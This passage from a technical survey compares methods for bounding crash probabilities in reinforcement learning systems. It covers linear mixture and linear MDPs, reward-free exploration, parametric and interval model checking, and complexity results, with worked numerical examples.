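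Hwang and Oh motivate this form with the proposition that, for an arbitrary set of features, no linear model can give a proper distribution. This is too strong if it means every feature set, because a mixture of ordinary probability models is valid for all weights in the simplex. The proposition does hold for badly chosen features. For example, if a single base "model" sums to one at one state-action pair and to two at another, no weight makes both rows valid. The conference version (Hwang and Oh, 2023) counts linear mixture MDPs among the models that fail, but a 2024 revision no longer names them.

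The mean of V at the next state is no longer linear in θ, so value-targeted regression does not apply. Hwang and Oh estimate θ by maximum likelihood with a ridge penalty, which has no closed-form solution. They prove that the true θ lies in an ellipsoid around the estimate. The ellipsoid's Gram matrix sums φφᵀ over all reachable next states, as in Li and colleagues' regression on every next state. Each θ in the ellipsoid gives a valid kernel, so the ellipsoid gives a confidence set over whole transition models without any correction.

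But its radius grows like 1/κ, where κ is a lower bound on the product of any two next-state probabilities. In the running example, κ is at most 0.112 × 0.048, so 1/κ is at least 186. If crashes had a probability of one in 10,000, 1/κ would be at least 89,000. The method is therefore weakest for the rare events that a verifier usually cares about. The paper also requires the lower bound to hold for every θ in the parameter space. This is impossible unless all reachable states have the same features, because large parameters push some probabilities towards zero. The assumption makes sense only for a bounded set of parameters. The regret bound is of order d√(H³T)/κ, though the abstract states it without κ.

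A likelihood set avoids κ in the confidence statement. It is convex for this model too, because the log-likelihood is concave in θ. Maximizing the probability of a single next state over a convex set of parameters is then a convex problem. Maximizing the probability of an event with several states, or the mean of a general V, usually is not a convex problem, whereas in a linear mixture all these quantities are linear in θ.

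Hwang and Oh tested their algorithm on RiverSwim with up to 20 states. With 20 states, the algorithm earned an average cumulative reward of 1,777 over ten runs, compared with 1,817 for the optimal policy, 682 for MatrixRL and 16 for UCRL-VTR. They tuned each algorithm's settings by grid search. They did not measure the accuracy of the estimated transition probabilities.

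## Collecting data before the property is known

In environments such as RiverSwim, the agent knows the reward from the start and explores to earn it. But a verifier may not know in advance which event matters. An accident elsewhere or a new regulation can raise a question that nobody had in mind when the agent collected its data. If the agent explored only where its own reward was high, those data may contain little information about the new question.

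Reward-free exploration addresses this problem in two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent runs K episodes without any reward and records what happens. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and, without interacting with the environment again, must return a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best possible. Chi Jin, Akshay Krishnamurthy and two co-authors formalised the setting for tabular MDPs in 2020. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all permitted rewards simultaneously, so the verifier may choose the reward after looking at the data.

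These guarantees cover the best policy for each reward, but a verifier usually wants to check a particular policy. If the reward is 1 for a crash, the best policy is the one most likely to crash, so planning estimates the highest crash probability of any policy. To check a given policy, the verifier needs an error bound on that policy's value. One of the proofs contains such a bound, though the theorems do not state it.

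### Choosing the most informative target

In a linear mixture MDP, a value-targeted regression learns about θ only through its target functions, and a learner without a reward has no value functions to use as targets. Zhang, Zhou and Gu (2021), in *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, solve this by having their algorithm, UCRL-RFE, construct both a reward and a target. They assume that the kernel is the same at every step. As before, φ_f(s,a) is the vector of means that the base models predict for a function f. Write ‖φ_f‖ for √(φ_fᵀΛ⁻¹φ_f), which measures how uncertain the mean of f still is. In each episode, the algorithm does three things:

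1. For every state-action pair at step h, it finds the largest ‖φ_f(s,a)‖ over all functions f with values between 0 and H − h. The exploration reward of the pair increases with this maximum, up to a cap of 1.
2. It plans optimistically for the exploration reward and runs the resulting policy.
3. At each visited pair, it takes the f that attains the maximum, regresses f(s') on φ_f(s,a) and updates Λ.

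In the planning phase, the algorithm runs value iteration for the supplied reward, using the estimated weights and a bonus of β‖φ_V‖, where β is of order H√d. The reward can be any function of state and action with values between 0 and 1.

In the running example, suppose λ = 1 and f takes values between 0 and 1. At first, the most uncertain function is the constant 1, with regressor (1, 1). Its target is 1 whichever state follows, so the first ten visits provide information only about the sum of the weights. At the eleventh visit, the algorithm switches to the indicator of N. In the long run, it divides the visits about equally among the constant, the indicator of N and the indicator of "G or C".

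After 10,000 visits, the ellipsoid extends about 0.20 from its centre in the direction (1, −1), compared with 2.9 when the goal's value function was the only target. The error bound for the crash probability is about ±0.028. In the long run, the targets do not distinguish a move to G from a move to C, but the regression still bounds the crash probability because the base models tie it to the probability of staying in N.

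Finding the most uncertain function means maximising a convex function, which is hard in general. For finite state spaces, Zhang and colleagues replace the Euclidean length in the objective with a sum of absolute values and call the result a linear program. The new objective is still convex, so maximising it can take a separate linear program for each pattern of signs, up to 2^d, which is manageable for d = 10 but not for d = 100. The approximation also multiplies the bound on the number of episodes by d.

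With exact maximisation, UCRL-RFE needs on the order of H⁵d²/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithms. A variant, UCRL-RFE+, weights observations by their estimated variance during exploration, which reduces the bound to H⁴d(H + d)/ε². For some linear mixture MDPs, every reward-free algorithm needs at least on the order of H²d/ε² episodes. UCRL-RFE+ matches this lower bound in its dependence on ε, and also on d if H is at least d.

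### One model for any planner

UCRL-RFE still needs the matrix Λ when it plans. Chen and colleagues pass only a single estimated model to the planning phase, which has no access to the recorded transitions. Any planning program can then use this model. If the program finds a policy within ε₀ of the best in the model, that policy is within order ε + ε₀ of the best in the true environment.

Their first exploration algorithm resembles UCRL-RFE but estimates separate weights for each step. At the end, it returns a model that is a valid transition kernel and whose weights θ̃ lie in the confidence ellipsoid, within β of the estimate θ̂ in the norm given by Λ.

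The proof uses both conditions. Let P̃ be the returned kernel and Ṽ the value function of some policy under P̃. The policy's values under P̃ and under the true kernel P differ by the expected sum, along the policy's path in the true environment, of the terms

[(P̃ − P)Ṽ](s,a) = (θ̃ − θ)·φ_Ṽ(s,a) ≤ ‖θ̃ − θ‖_Λ · ‖φ_Ṽ(s,a)‖.

The first factor is at most 2β if the ellipsoid contains both θ̃ and θ. The second factor, the uncertainty of Ṽ, is at most the maximum that the exploration reward measures, because the valid kernel keeps Ṽ between 0 and H. An invalid kernel, such as one with weights of −1 and 2, could put Ṽ far outside that range, and the argument would fail.

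Nothing in this argument depends on the policy or the reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the value of every policy, for every reward with values between 0 and 1, is at most

12H²d √(log(4H³KB²/δ) · log(1 + KH²B²/d) / K).

A verifier can therefore evaluate any policy in the model and add this margin. However, the constants are large, so a margin of 0.1 requires about 2 × 10¹³ episodes when d = H = 10, B = 1 and δ = 0.05.

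Since the maximum is over all functions with values between 0 and H, the exploration reward also bounds the total variation distance between the estimated and true rows. This distance becomes small on average along the path of every policy. It may stay large at state-action pairs that no policy is likely to reach, but errors there hardly affect any policy's value. This guarantee applies to the model itself and does not depend on the number of states.

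The first algorithm needs on the order of d²H⁴/ε² episodes. A second algorithm measures uncertainty over whole trajectories. It keeps the valid kernels that lie in the intersection of five ellipsoids, and before each episode it searches for the policy, reward and kernel with the greatest total uncertainty. This joint search reduces the leading term to (d²H³ + dH⁴)/ε². If d ≥ H and ε ≤ H/√d, the bound is of order d²H³/ε², which matches the paper's lower bound. If the kernel is the same at every step, as UCRL-RFE assumes, the upper bounds of both algorithms fall by another factor of H.

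### Many rewards without an estimate of μ

In a linear MDP, the regressor φ(s,a) is the same for every target, so the learner does not have to choose a target function during exploration. It only needs to visit state-action pairs whose features cover all the directions that some policy can reach.

*On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) adapts LSVI-UCB for this purpose, using the bonus β‖φ(s,a)‖, capped at H and divided by H, as the exploration reward. After enough episodes, the bonus is small on average along the path of every policy, because the agent would otherwise have followed a policy that collects more of it. The planning phase runs least-squares value iteration on the recorded transitions with the supplied reward. Like LSVI-UCB, the method never estimates the measures μ.

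The reward at each step h must have the form r(s,a) = φ(s,a)·η_h, with values between 0 and 1 and ‖η_h‖₂ ≤ √d. There are infinitely many such rewards, but each has only d coefficients per step, so the value functions that planning can produce still form a class with a small cover. A covering argument then gives a single confidence bound that holds for all these value functions, with β of order dH. The algorithm needs on the order of d³H⁶/ε² episodes. Chen and colleagues report that their analysis would reduce this by a factor of H².

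Wagenmaker and colleagues improve the dependence on d by collecting separate data for each step, the remedy described above for properties that extend over several steps. The cover then no longer has to include the d² entries of the bonus matrix, which reduces β to order H√d.

Their exploration algorithm groups feature vectors by how hard they are to reach. If no policy reaches a group with probability above 2^(1−i), the algorithm tolerates an uncertainty proportional to 2^i there, so each group adds about the same amount to the total error. Collecting one sample from group i takes on the order of 2^i episodes, but the number of samples needed falls by a factor of 4^i. The harder groups therefore add little to the leading term, and the total is of order

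d²H⁵/ε² + d^4.5 H⁶/ε.

The table compares the bounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, for d = H = 10 and ε = 0.1.

| Result | Class | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL-RFE | Mixture | H⁵d²/ε² | 10⁹ |
| UCRL-RFE+ | Mixture | H⁴d(H + d)/ε² | 2 × 10⁸ |
| Chen and colleagues, first algorithm | Mixture | d²H⁴/ε² | 10⁸ |
| Chen and colleagues, second algorithm, leading term | Mixture | (d²H³ + dH⁴)/ε² | 2 × 10⁷ |
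| Wang and colleagues | Linear MDP | d³H⁶/ε² | 10¹¹ |
| Wagenmaker and colleagues, leading term | Linear MDP | d²H⁵/ε² | 10⁹ |
| Wagenmaker and colleagues, both terms | Linear MDP | d²H⁵/ε² + d^4.5 H⁶/ε | 3 × 10¹¹ |

For Wagenmaker and colleagues, the second term dominates until ε falls below about 0.0003, and their total is smaller than Wang and colleagues' total only when ε is below about 0.03. The two classes can be compared only roughly, because d is a different quantity in each.

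Wagenmaker and colleagues also prove that a learner who knows the reward from the start needs at least on the order of d²H²/ε² episodes in some linear MDP. They conclude that reward-free learning is no harder than ordinary learning, apart from factors of H. This conclusion concerns the worst linear MDP of dimension d, and their proof uses one with a continuous sphere of actions. In tabular MDPs, reward-free learning is harder. Ignoring H, learning for one known reward takes on the order of |S||A|/ε² episodes, while learning for all rewards takes on the order of |S|²|A|/ε², which is about 100 times as many when there are 100 states.

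### Rewards outside the class

Covering many rewards narrows the gap between value-level and model-level guarantees. In a linear mixture MDP it closes the gap, because the exploration reward accounts for every bounded function. In a linear MDP, the guarantee covers only rewards that are linear in φ. This excludes a reward for states in which the warning light from the earlier example is on, since the light does not affect the features and the reward is therefore not linear in φ.

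A reward for entering a crash state does qualify, but the verifier does not know its coefficient vector μ(C). She can instead label each recorded transition 1 if it ended in C and 0 otherwise. Wagenmaker and colleagues note that for linear rewards the procedure needs reward values only on the observed trajectories, and that it extends to random rewards. But the labels add noise that depends on the event, so the guarantee again covers only an event or list of events chosen independently of the data.

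Wagenmaker and colleagues also remark that their procedure needs little modification to handle non-linear rewards if the learner can look up the reward at every state-action pair. Here too, this holds for a non-linear reward chosen independently of the data, but not for all such rewards at once.

A similar problem arises if the policy under test takes a safe action in every state that appears in the data and a dangerous one elsewhere. A regression on those data would predict that the policy is safe. A policy trained on the same data might behave this way without anyone intending it. The guarantee from a linear mixture MDP's confidence set still holds for such policies. In a linear MDP, the verifier can instead use the optimistic value for a qualifying crash reward, which bounds the crash probability of every policy but may be far higher than that of the policy she is testing.

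Even guarantees about policies seem to require some knowledge of the transitions. Wang and colleagues show that when the optimal action values are linear in φ but the transitions are not, reward-free learning can take a number of episodes exponential in H, even in a deterministic environment.

### Optimal actions do not determine the kernel

A learner could satisfy the reward-free definition perfectly and still have a wrong transition model. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) examines what an observer can infer about a finite discounted MDP from the exact optimal actions for every reward r(s,a). Given a strictly positive transition kernel on n states, the kernels near it that have the same optimal actions for every reward form a family of dimension n(n − 1). For three states with two actions each, a kernel has 12 free numbers, and the family has six dimensions.

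The running example gives a simple member of such a family. Suppose the example continues after G and C, and every row of the kernel gives N a probability above 0.04. Moving 0.04 from N to C in every row raises the crash probability at the first pair from 0.048 to 0.088. For any reward r(s,a), this changes the value of every action in every state by the same constant, so the optimal actions stay the same. This matters to a verifier because an agent can act optimally for all such rewards while its model understates the crash probability by almost half.

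A reward-free learner can still estimate crash probabilities, because it has transition data and value estimates as well as the policies. But a verifier given only the policies cannot recover those probabilities, no matter how many state-action rewards the policies cover.

Allowing rewards r(s,a,s') to depend on the next state removes most of the ambiguity. Batra proves that the optimal actions for all such rewards determine every row of transition probabilities at a state with at least two actions. But these rewards include ones for reaching any arbitrary set of next states, and in a linear MDP with many next states, the reward-free theorems do not cover all of them at once.

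## Checking a safety property against each kind of estimate

Suppose a verifier is checking how likely the system in the running example is to crash within ten steps. Whenever the system is in N, its transition row is (0.90 − 0.30θ₂, 0.09 + 0.11θ₂, 0.01 + 0.19θ₂), and a run ends when it reaches G or C. The data restrict θ₂ to between 0.1 and 0.3, about the precision that regression on every next state reaches after 10,000 visits.

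### Ten steps with a mixture

Let n and c be the probabilities of moving from N to N and from N to C. To crash at step k, the system has to stay in N for k − 1 steps and then move to C. The probability of a crash within ten steps is therefore

c(1 + n + n² + … + n⁹) = c(1 − n¹⁰)/(1 − n).

The crash probability is 0.029 × 5.78 = 0.168 at θ₂ = 0.1 and 0.067 × 4.62 = 0.310 at θ₂ = 0.3, and it increases in between. So the true crash probability lies in [0.168, 0.310] whenever the confidence set contains the true weights. The true value is 0.248.

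At the set's confidence level, the system meets a limit of 0.35 and violates a limit of 0.15. A limit of 0.25 stays undecided until more data narrow the range.

The same set also bounds the probability of reaching the goal within ten steps. Replacing c with the probability of moving to G gives [0.569, 0.584]. The verifier needs no new data and no extra failure probability, even if she chose the question after seeing the first answer. The range is narrow because a larger θ₂ makes a move to G more likely at each step but also shortens the time the system spends in N, and these two effects nearly cancel.

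Both calculations use a single θ₂ for all ten steps, whereas the backward recursion behind upper occupancy bounds uses the worst θ₂ at each step. For the crash, the worst value is always 0.3, so the bound stays at 0.310. For the goal, the worst value depends on how many steps remain, so the range widens to [0.558, 0.600]. The wider range is the correct one if the true weights can change from step to step.

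### One θ for every state

Sharing θ₂ across states matters more when it affects them in different ways. Suppose the system passes through two states in turn, with a crash risk of 0.01 + 0.19θ₂ at the first and 0.20 − 0.19θ₂ at the second. If both states share one θ₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, the probability of a crash at either state is at most 0.205. If θ₂ may differ between the states, the worst case is θ₂ = 0.3 at the first and 0.1 at the second, which raises the bound to 0.236. A verifier with a limit of 0.22 would then reject a system that meets the limit under every model with a single θ₂ in this range.

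The gap can be much larger. Suppose a crash requires two faults in a row, with probability θ₂ for the first and 1 − θ₂ for the second. Simulating either base model alone gives a crash probability of zero, so testing only the base models can miss the worst case. An equal mixture gives 0.25, the true maximum. Treating the states separately lets θ₂ differ between the two faults, which gives an upper bound of 1 and makes the bound useless.

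One remedy is to split the range of θ₂ and treat the states separately only within each piece. In the example with two crash risks, two pieces lower the bound from 0.236 to 0.220, and four pieces lower it to 0.213. Replacing shared parameters with separate ones in this way is called *parameter lifting*. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (2025) applies it repeatedly, refining the abstraction of a parametric Markov chain until it can determine whether the property holds. Refinement takes more computation as the number of weights grows. With ten weights that sum to one, nine are free, so halving each free range once produces 2⁹ = 512 pieces.

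### Model checkers for parametric and uncertain models

Researchers in formal verification study these problems under other names. In a parametric MDP, the transition probabilities are expressions in unknown parameters, and a linear mixture MDP is the case where the expressions are linear. An uncertain or robust MDP has a set of allowed transition kernels. The simplest kind, an interval MDP, has a lower and an upper bound for each transition probability.

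Safety properties are often written in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which can express requirements such as "the probability of reaching a crash before the goal is at most 0.35". A model checker is a program that decides whether a model satisfies such a formula. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses PCTL to specify what a policy learned from data must achieve. *Probabilistic Bisimulations for PCTL Model Checking of Interval MDPs* (Hashemi, Hatefi and Krčál, 2014) credits Puggelli and colleagues (2013) with work on verifying PCTL properties under convex uncertainty. According to its title, that 2013 work gives a polynomial-time method.

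Another line of research learns the parameters from data. Polgreen and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Experiment Design for Data-Efficient Verification of Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, automate the choice of experiments so that verification needs less data. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, build a confidence set for the parameters in three steps:

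1. They count the observed transitions and pool those whose probabilities have the same expression.
2. For each expression, they compute a standard confidence interval for a proportion, dividing the failure probability δ among the expressions.
3. They keep every θ that is consistent with all the intervals.

For linear expressions, the result is a polytope, a region bounded by flat faces. Suppose 10,000 visits in the running example give 8,400 moves to N, 1,120 to G and 480 to C. At 95% confidence, the three intervals together restrict θ₂ to between about 0.17 and 0.23. The probability of a crash within ten steps is then between about 0.226 and 0.268.

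These intervals treat the number of visits as fixed in advance, but in recorded runs that number can depend on the outcomes. In the running example, a run keeps visiting N until it crashes or reaches the goal. Schnitzer and colleagues assume independent samples in their proofs but sample whole trajectories in their experiments. A verifier can avoid the problem by fixing the number of visits beforehand or by using a bound that holds at all times simultaneously, such as the one by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues.

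Finding the exact worst case over a shared θ is hard, so Schnitzer and colleagues enlarge the set in one of several ways. The tightest version lets each state-action pair use its own θ from the polytope, so each backup requires a small linear program. Another version takes less computation because it replaces each expression with the interval between its smallest and largest values over the polytope. This gives an ordinary interval MDP, which existing tools solve quickly.

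The table shows how much precision such enlargements lose in the running example when θ₂ is between 0.1 and 0.3. Its last row replaces the base models with the smallest total variation ball around the true transition row that contains all the mixture rows.

| Rows allowed at N | Crash within ten steps, at most | Goal within ten steps, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One θ₂ for all steps | 0.310 | 0.569 |
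| A new θ₂ at each step | 0.310 | 0.558 |
| Any row whose entries lie in their intervals | 0.335 | 0.506 |
| Any row within total variation distance 0.03 | 0.402 | 0.423 |

Schnitzer and colleagues added their methods to the probabilistic model checker PRISM and tested them on 100,000 simulated trajectories from each benchmark. They bounded, with 99.9% confidence, the value of the policy that is optimal in the true model. In the aircraft benchmark, the value is the probability of crossing a grid without a collision. In the rover benchmark, it is the probability of reaching a target without losing contact with the controller for too long. In the betting game, it is the expected amount of money after 150 rounds.

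| Benchmark | States | Separate intervals | Intervals refined through θ | Own θ for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 294,458 | 0.628 to 0.920 | 0.754 to 0.850 | 0.769 to 0.838 |
| Betting game | 93,825 | 17.5 to 263 | 56.5 to 65.5 | 56.5 to 65.5 |
| Mars rover | 1,749,083 | 0 to 0.877 | 0.599 to 0.635 | no result in two hours |

Most of the improvement comes from using the shared parameters during estimation. With separate intervals, the verifier can guarantee nothing about the rover's success, although the same data are enough to show that the rover succeeds at least 59.9% of the time. The experiments do not measure the remaining loss from letting θ differ between pairs, because none of them solves the problem with one shared θ. In the aircraft benchmark, that loss is at most 0.069, the width of the tightest range.

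Some benchmarks contain products of unknown parameters, such as the sensitivities of an underwater glider to horizontal and vertical currents. A linear mixture can represent a product xy as an additional weight z, but this loses the dependence of z on x and y. Schnitzer and colleagues add linear inequalities, known as McCormick envelopes, that restore part of it. For example, if x lies between 0.1 and 0.3 and y lies between 0.2 and 0.4, then at x = 0.2 and y = 0.3 the inequalities keep z between 0.05 and 0.07, and the true product is 0.06.

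They also tried ellipsoids in place of polytopes. Allowing each pair its own θ from the ellipsoid exceeded the time limit on every benchmark, so they converted the ellipsoids to intervals. They report that the polytopes gave consistently tighter results, but in their table the ellipsoid gave the tighter refined interval for the largest aircraft model (0.768 to 0.844, compared with 0.754 to 0.850 for the polytope).

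That exception may come from an ellipsoid that is too small. Its radius treats the indicators of different next states as separate observations, each with R = ½. If a pair has two outcomes with probabilities θ and 1 − θ, every visit then enters the Gram matrix twice, although it gives only one independent observation. The Hoeffding's lemma argument in the section on next-state regression requires R = 1/√2, which would make these ellipsoids about 40% wider.

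### How hard the exact check is

If every state-action pair has its own set of rows, checking a given policy is easy. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) proves that computing a fixed policy's worst-case value takes polynomial time in discounted problems where each set is a polytope given by linear inequalities. Deciding whether some policy achieves a required worst-case value is in NP, meaning that a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for this decision problem would also solve parity games, a class of two-player games for which nobody has found one.

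With shared parameters, even checking a fixed policy can be hard. A fixed policy turns a parametric MDP into a parametric Markov chain, and the verifier must determine whether any allowed parameters make the crash probability reach the limit. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Katoen and colleagues, 2020) proves that this is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many variables has a real root. The problem is complete for the existential theory of the reals, a class that contains NP and lies within PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of such problems, lists the result even for chains without cycles, so a finite horizon does not make the check easier.

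The proofs use models in which each transition probability is a constant, a parameter x, or 1 − x. These are linear mixtures if the base models may have negative entries and one weight is fixed at one. The hardness therefore applies to linear mixtures in general, not only to models with complicated polynomials.

However, the hardness result applies only when the number of parameters grows with the problem. Junges and colleagues build on an earlier result that a parametric Markov chain can be checked exactly in polynomial time if that number is fixed. Restricting the weights to an ellipsoid adds one polynomial inequality, so the result still applies to a mixture with, say, ten weights. The exponent can depend on the number of weights, so the algorithm may still be too slow in practice.

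| Question | Rows chosen separately | Weights shared, d fixed | Weights shared, any d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this policy meet the limit in the worst case? | polynomial time | polynomial time | complete for the existential theory of the reals |
| Does some policy meet it in the worst case? | in NP, at least as hard as parity games | — | NP-hard |

Schnitzer and colleagues attribute the last entry to Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), who proved it for general uncertainty sets. Junges and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of parameters, the related question of whether some parameters make every policy, or at least one policy, meet a limit is in NP. This differs from asking whether one policy meets the limit under all parameters, so the table leaves that entry blank.

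Someone verifying a given policy has two reasonable options. She can let each pair have its own θ, which is fast and gives a valid but possibly loose bound. If that bound is too loose to show whether the property holds and d is small, she can split the set of weights into pieces and repeat the calculation on each one.

### Planning for a change in the weights

So far, the set of weights has described what remains uncertain about one environment given the data. The environment may also change after the data are collected. In *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Liu and Xu (2025) look for policies that perform well under every mixture whose weights lie within a distance ρ of the original weights. The distance can be total variation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence or the χ² divergence.

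With total variation, the worst case at a single step moves ρ of the weight from the safest base model to the riskiest. For weights (0.8, 0.2) and ρ = 0.1, this raises the crash probability from 0.048 to 0.067. The ball around (0.8, 0.2) contains exactly the weights with θ₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, so it gives the same ten-step bound of 0.310. This range, though, is an assumption about how much the environment could change, so more data would not narrow it.

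A verifier should allow for both sources of uncertainty. If the data put θ₂ between 0.1 and 0.3 and the environment may then shift by another 0.1, θ₂ can be as high as 0.4, and the bound on the crash probability rises to 0.358. Liu and Xu's main algorithm likewise takes the worst case over the confidence set and then over the ball around each of its members.

They estimate the weights by regressing on the next states, as Li and colleagues do, because they found a problem with data coverage when they tried value targets. The analysis assumes that every possible transition has a probability above some p_min, so the regression includes only about 1/p_min next states per state-action pair. For total variation, the loss in worst-case reward after K recorded episodes is of order dH²C/√K, up to logarithmic factors, where C measures how well the data cover the situations that the best robust policy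 encounters.

Two features limit how much a verifier can use this work. The set allows a different θ at every state-action pair, so it is as loose as the relaxation that gives each pair its own θ. The main algorithm also relies on a planning oracle that Liu and Xu describe as computationally intractable. Their practical versions insert the estimated weights into the worst-case formula and leave out the confidence set. These versions protect against a shift in the environment but give no guarantee against estimation errors.

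Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, assume that the parameters of each new environment come from an unknown distribution, and they learn from a sample of environments. Their guarantee bounds the risk that a policy falls short of a stated performance level in a new environment. It suits a fleet of similar machines better than a single system, because it permits failures in a small share of environments.

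### Ten steps in a linear MDP

Without base models, the verifier can still bound the crash probability by treating the crash as a reward. Suppose she wants to check a policy π that she fixed before seeing the data. She sets U(C) = 1 and U(G) = 0 at every step, and U(N) = 0 after the last step. She then works backwards. For each step, she regresses the next state's value U(s') on the features and sets

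U(s) = min{φ(s,π(s))·ŵ + β‖φ(s,π(s))‖, 1}.

This is least-squares value iteration with the policy's own action in place of the best one. As in LSVI-UCB, the bonus keeps the estimate from falling below the true value.

To avoid the covering argument, the verifier can use separate data for each step. Suppose she has ten batches of 10,000 visits to the pair with features (0.8, 0.2). Dividing a failure probability of 5% among the ten regressions gives each one 0.5%. With λ = 1, the bonus is then 0.036. If the estimated means happen to be exact, the upper bound after ten steps is

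(0.048 + 0.036) × 5.16 = 0.434.

The factor 5.16 is the expected number of the ten steps that begin in N, and the calculation adds the bonus at each of those steps. The same method with the bonus subtracted gives a lower bound of 0.391 on the probability of reaching the goal. This second calculation uses different regression targets, so it requires its own ten regressions and its own share of the failure probability.

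The mixture gave 0.310 and 0.569 from a tenth of the data. The linear MDP needs almost 100,000 visits per step, or nearly a million in total, to bring the crash bound down to 0.310. The comparison favours the mixture because its verifier started with two simulators that, in the right proportions, reproduce the environment exactly.

If the policy takes actions whose features the data barely cover, the bonus exceeds one and the bound is trivial. A trivial bound at least makes the gap in the data visible. Without the bonus, the estimated crash probability for the same policy could be low despite that gap.

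### Properties that depend on the order of events

Some safety properties concern sequences of events, such as "the system never crashes without a warning on the previous step". Model checkers usually handle them with an automaton, which reads the states one by one and stores only the information about past states needed to check the property. The following extension to the two MDP classes is derived from their definitions and is not a published theorem.

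Let q be the automaton's current state and τ(q,s') its next state after the system enters s'. Let V_h(s,q) be the probability that the automaton ends in a state that signals a violation, given that the system is in s at step h. If the policy takes action a, then

V_h(s,q) = Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) V_{h+1}(s', τ(q,s')).

For a fixed q, the last factor is a function of s' alone. Call it g_q(s'). In a linear MDP, its mean is

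Σ_{s'} φ(s,a)·μ(s') g_q(s') = φ(s,a)·w_q, where w_q = Σ_{s'} g_q(s')μ(s').

The verifier can therefore run one regression for each step and each automaton state, using the original d features. Each recorded transition can be used in all of these regressions, whatever state the automaton would have been in at the time, because the kernel does not depend on q. Dividing the failure probability among the H|Q| regressions, where |Q| is the number of automaton states, adds only a logarithmic term to the bound. The policy may depend on q as well as on s.

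For example, suppose again that N consists of two states, one with a warning light off and one with it on, and that the system moves to them with probabilities 0.80 and 0.04. The automaton records whether the light was on in the previous state. With one step left, the probability of a crash without warning is 0.048 if the light is off and zero if it is on. With two steps left and the light off, the target g_q is 0.048 for "light off", 0 for "light on", 0 for G and 1 for C. Its mean is 0.80 × 0.048 + 0.048 = 0.0864, slightly below the 0.088 probability of a crash of any kind.

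LSVI-UCB's confidence statement does not cover this target, because the light does not affect the features. The verifier's separate regressions do cover it if she chose the automaton before looking at the data.

In a linear mixture MDP, the weights θ stay the same when the MDP is combined with an automaton. Multiplying each base model Pᵢ(s'|s,a) by an indicator that τ(q,s') is the next automaton state gives the base models for the combined system. The confidence set therefore stays valid for every automaton, including one chosen later, at the same failure probability. Only the computation grows, since verification has to cover |S||Q| combined states. An automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula it represents, so the extra computation can matter for both linear MDPs and linear mixture MDPs.

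Formulas with nested probabilities, such as "the system never enters a state from which the crash probability exceeds 10%", need more than one automaton. The verifier must first decide which states have a crash probability above 10%, and with uncertain data she cannot decide this for every state. She can treat the undecided states as forbidden, which keeps the check safe but may lead her to reject a good policy.

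### What another party can re-check

After the mixture check, a verifier can publish the base models, the inequalities that define the set of weights, and the resulting upper bound U for each state. Another party can then confirm in one pass that no allowed row violates the inequality between U at one step and U at the next, without having to trust the program that computed the bound. They can also load the same set into a different tool to check another property.

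The linear MDP has no comparable confidence set over whole transition models when there are many next states. The transition kernel implied by its regressions may contain negative entries, but model checkers such as PRISM take probabilities as input. Even if the kernel were repaired, its guarantee would hold only for the regression targets that the confidence statement covers.

A second verifier can still repeat the regressions if she has the data, but she has to trust that the first verifier fixed the targets beforehand and did not try many properties before reporting one. Registering the list of properties before collecting data would guard against this. The list cannot include every event, because bounding all events at once requires a number of samples that grows with the number of states. If there are few next states, or if the next-state features are known, this problem goes away and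 a linear MDP can also supply a set of kernels that others can check.

### Testing the assumed form

All these guarantees assume that the true kernel has the stated form. For a mixture, the data can contradict this assumption. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that if the model is correct, the true parameters satisfy all the intervals at once with probability at least 1 − δ. So if no parameters satisfy them all, the verifier can reject the model at significance level δ and return to the separate intervals, which do not depend on the assumed structure.

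Suppose the true row in the running example is (0.75, 0.10, 0.15), which no mixture of the two simulators can produce. Matching the probability of staying in N requires θ₂ = 0.50, matching the probability of reaching the goal requires 0.09, and matching the crash probability requires 0.74. After 10,000 visits, the intervals around these values do not overlap, so the confidence set is empty and the verifier learns that her simulators are inadequate.

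The ellipsoid from next-state regression would not reveal this. Least squares always finds a best fit, here with θ₂ near 0.53, and the ellipsoid is centred on that fit, so it is never empty. Restricting the weights to valid kernels does not help because the best fit is itself a valid kernel. With the radius based on Hoeffding's lemma, the ellipsoid gives a crash probability between about 0.09 and 0.13, which excludes the true value of 0.15. The verifier would therefore certify a limit of 0.14 that the system violates.

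An ellipsoid becomes a useful test when it contains no valid kernel, or when the verifier combines it with something that does not depend on the base models, such as confidence intervals for the observed frequencies. Searching for a valid kernel is a convex problem for linear mixtures. For parametric MDPs with general polynomial expressions, Junges and colleagues note that even deciding whether any parameters give valid probabilities is as hard as the existential theory of the reals.

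Linear MDPs allow a similar test. If the crash probabilities at features (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5) are 0.048 and 0.105, the probability at (0.65, 0.35) must be 0.0765. A crash frequency of 0.12 after 10,000 visits there would rule out the assumed features. With two features and only two visited state-action pairs, no such test would be possible, because some pair of measures fits any two rows.

Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. The test misses deviations smaller than the intervals and any error at a state-action pair the agent never visited. The second kind of error is more serious for a mixture, whose main advantage is that it carries information from visited pairs to unvisited ones. If the simulators are right in normal operation but wrong near an accident, data from normal operation will produce a narrow confidence set and a false bound that appears reliable. Both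 model classes also assume that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so a relevant variable missing from the state can invalidate the result in the same way.

### Searching a large state space

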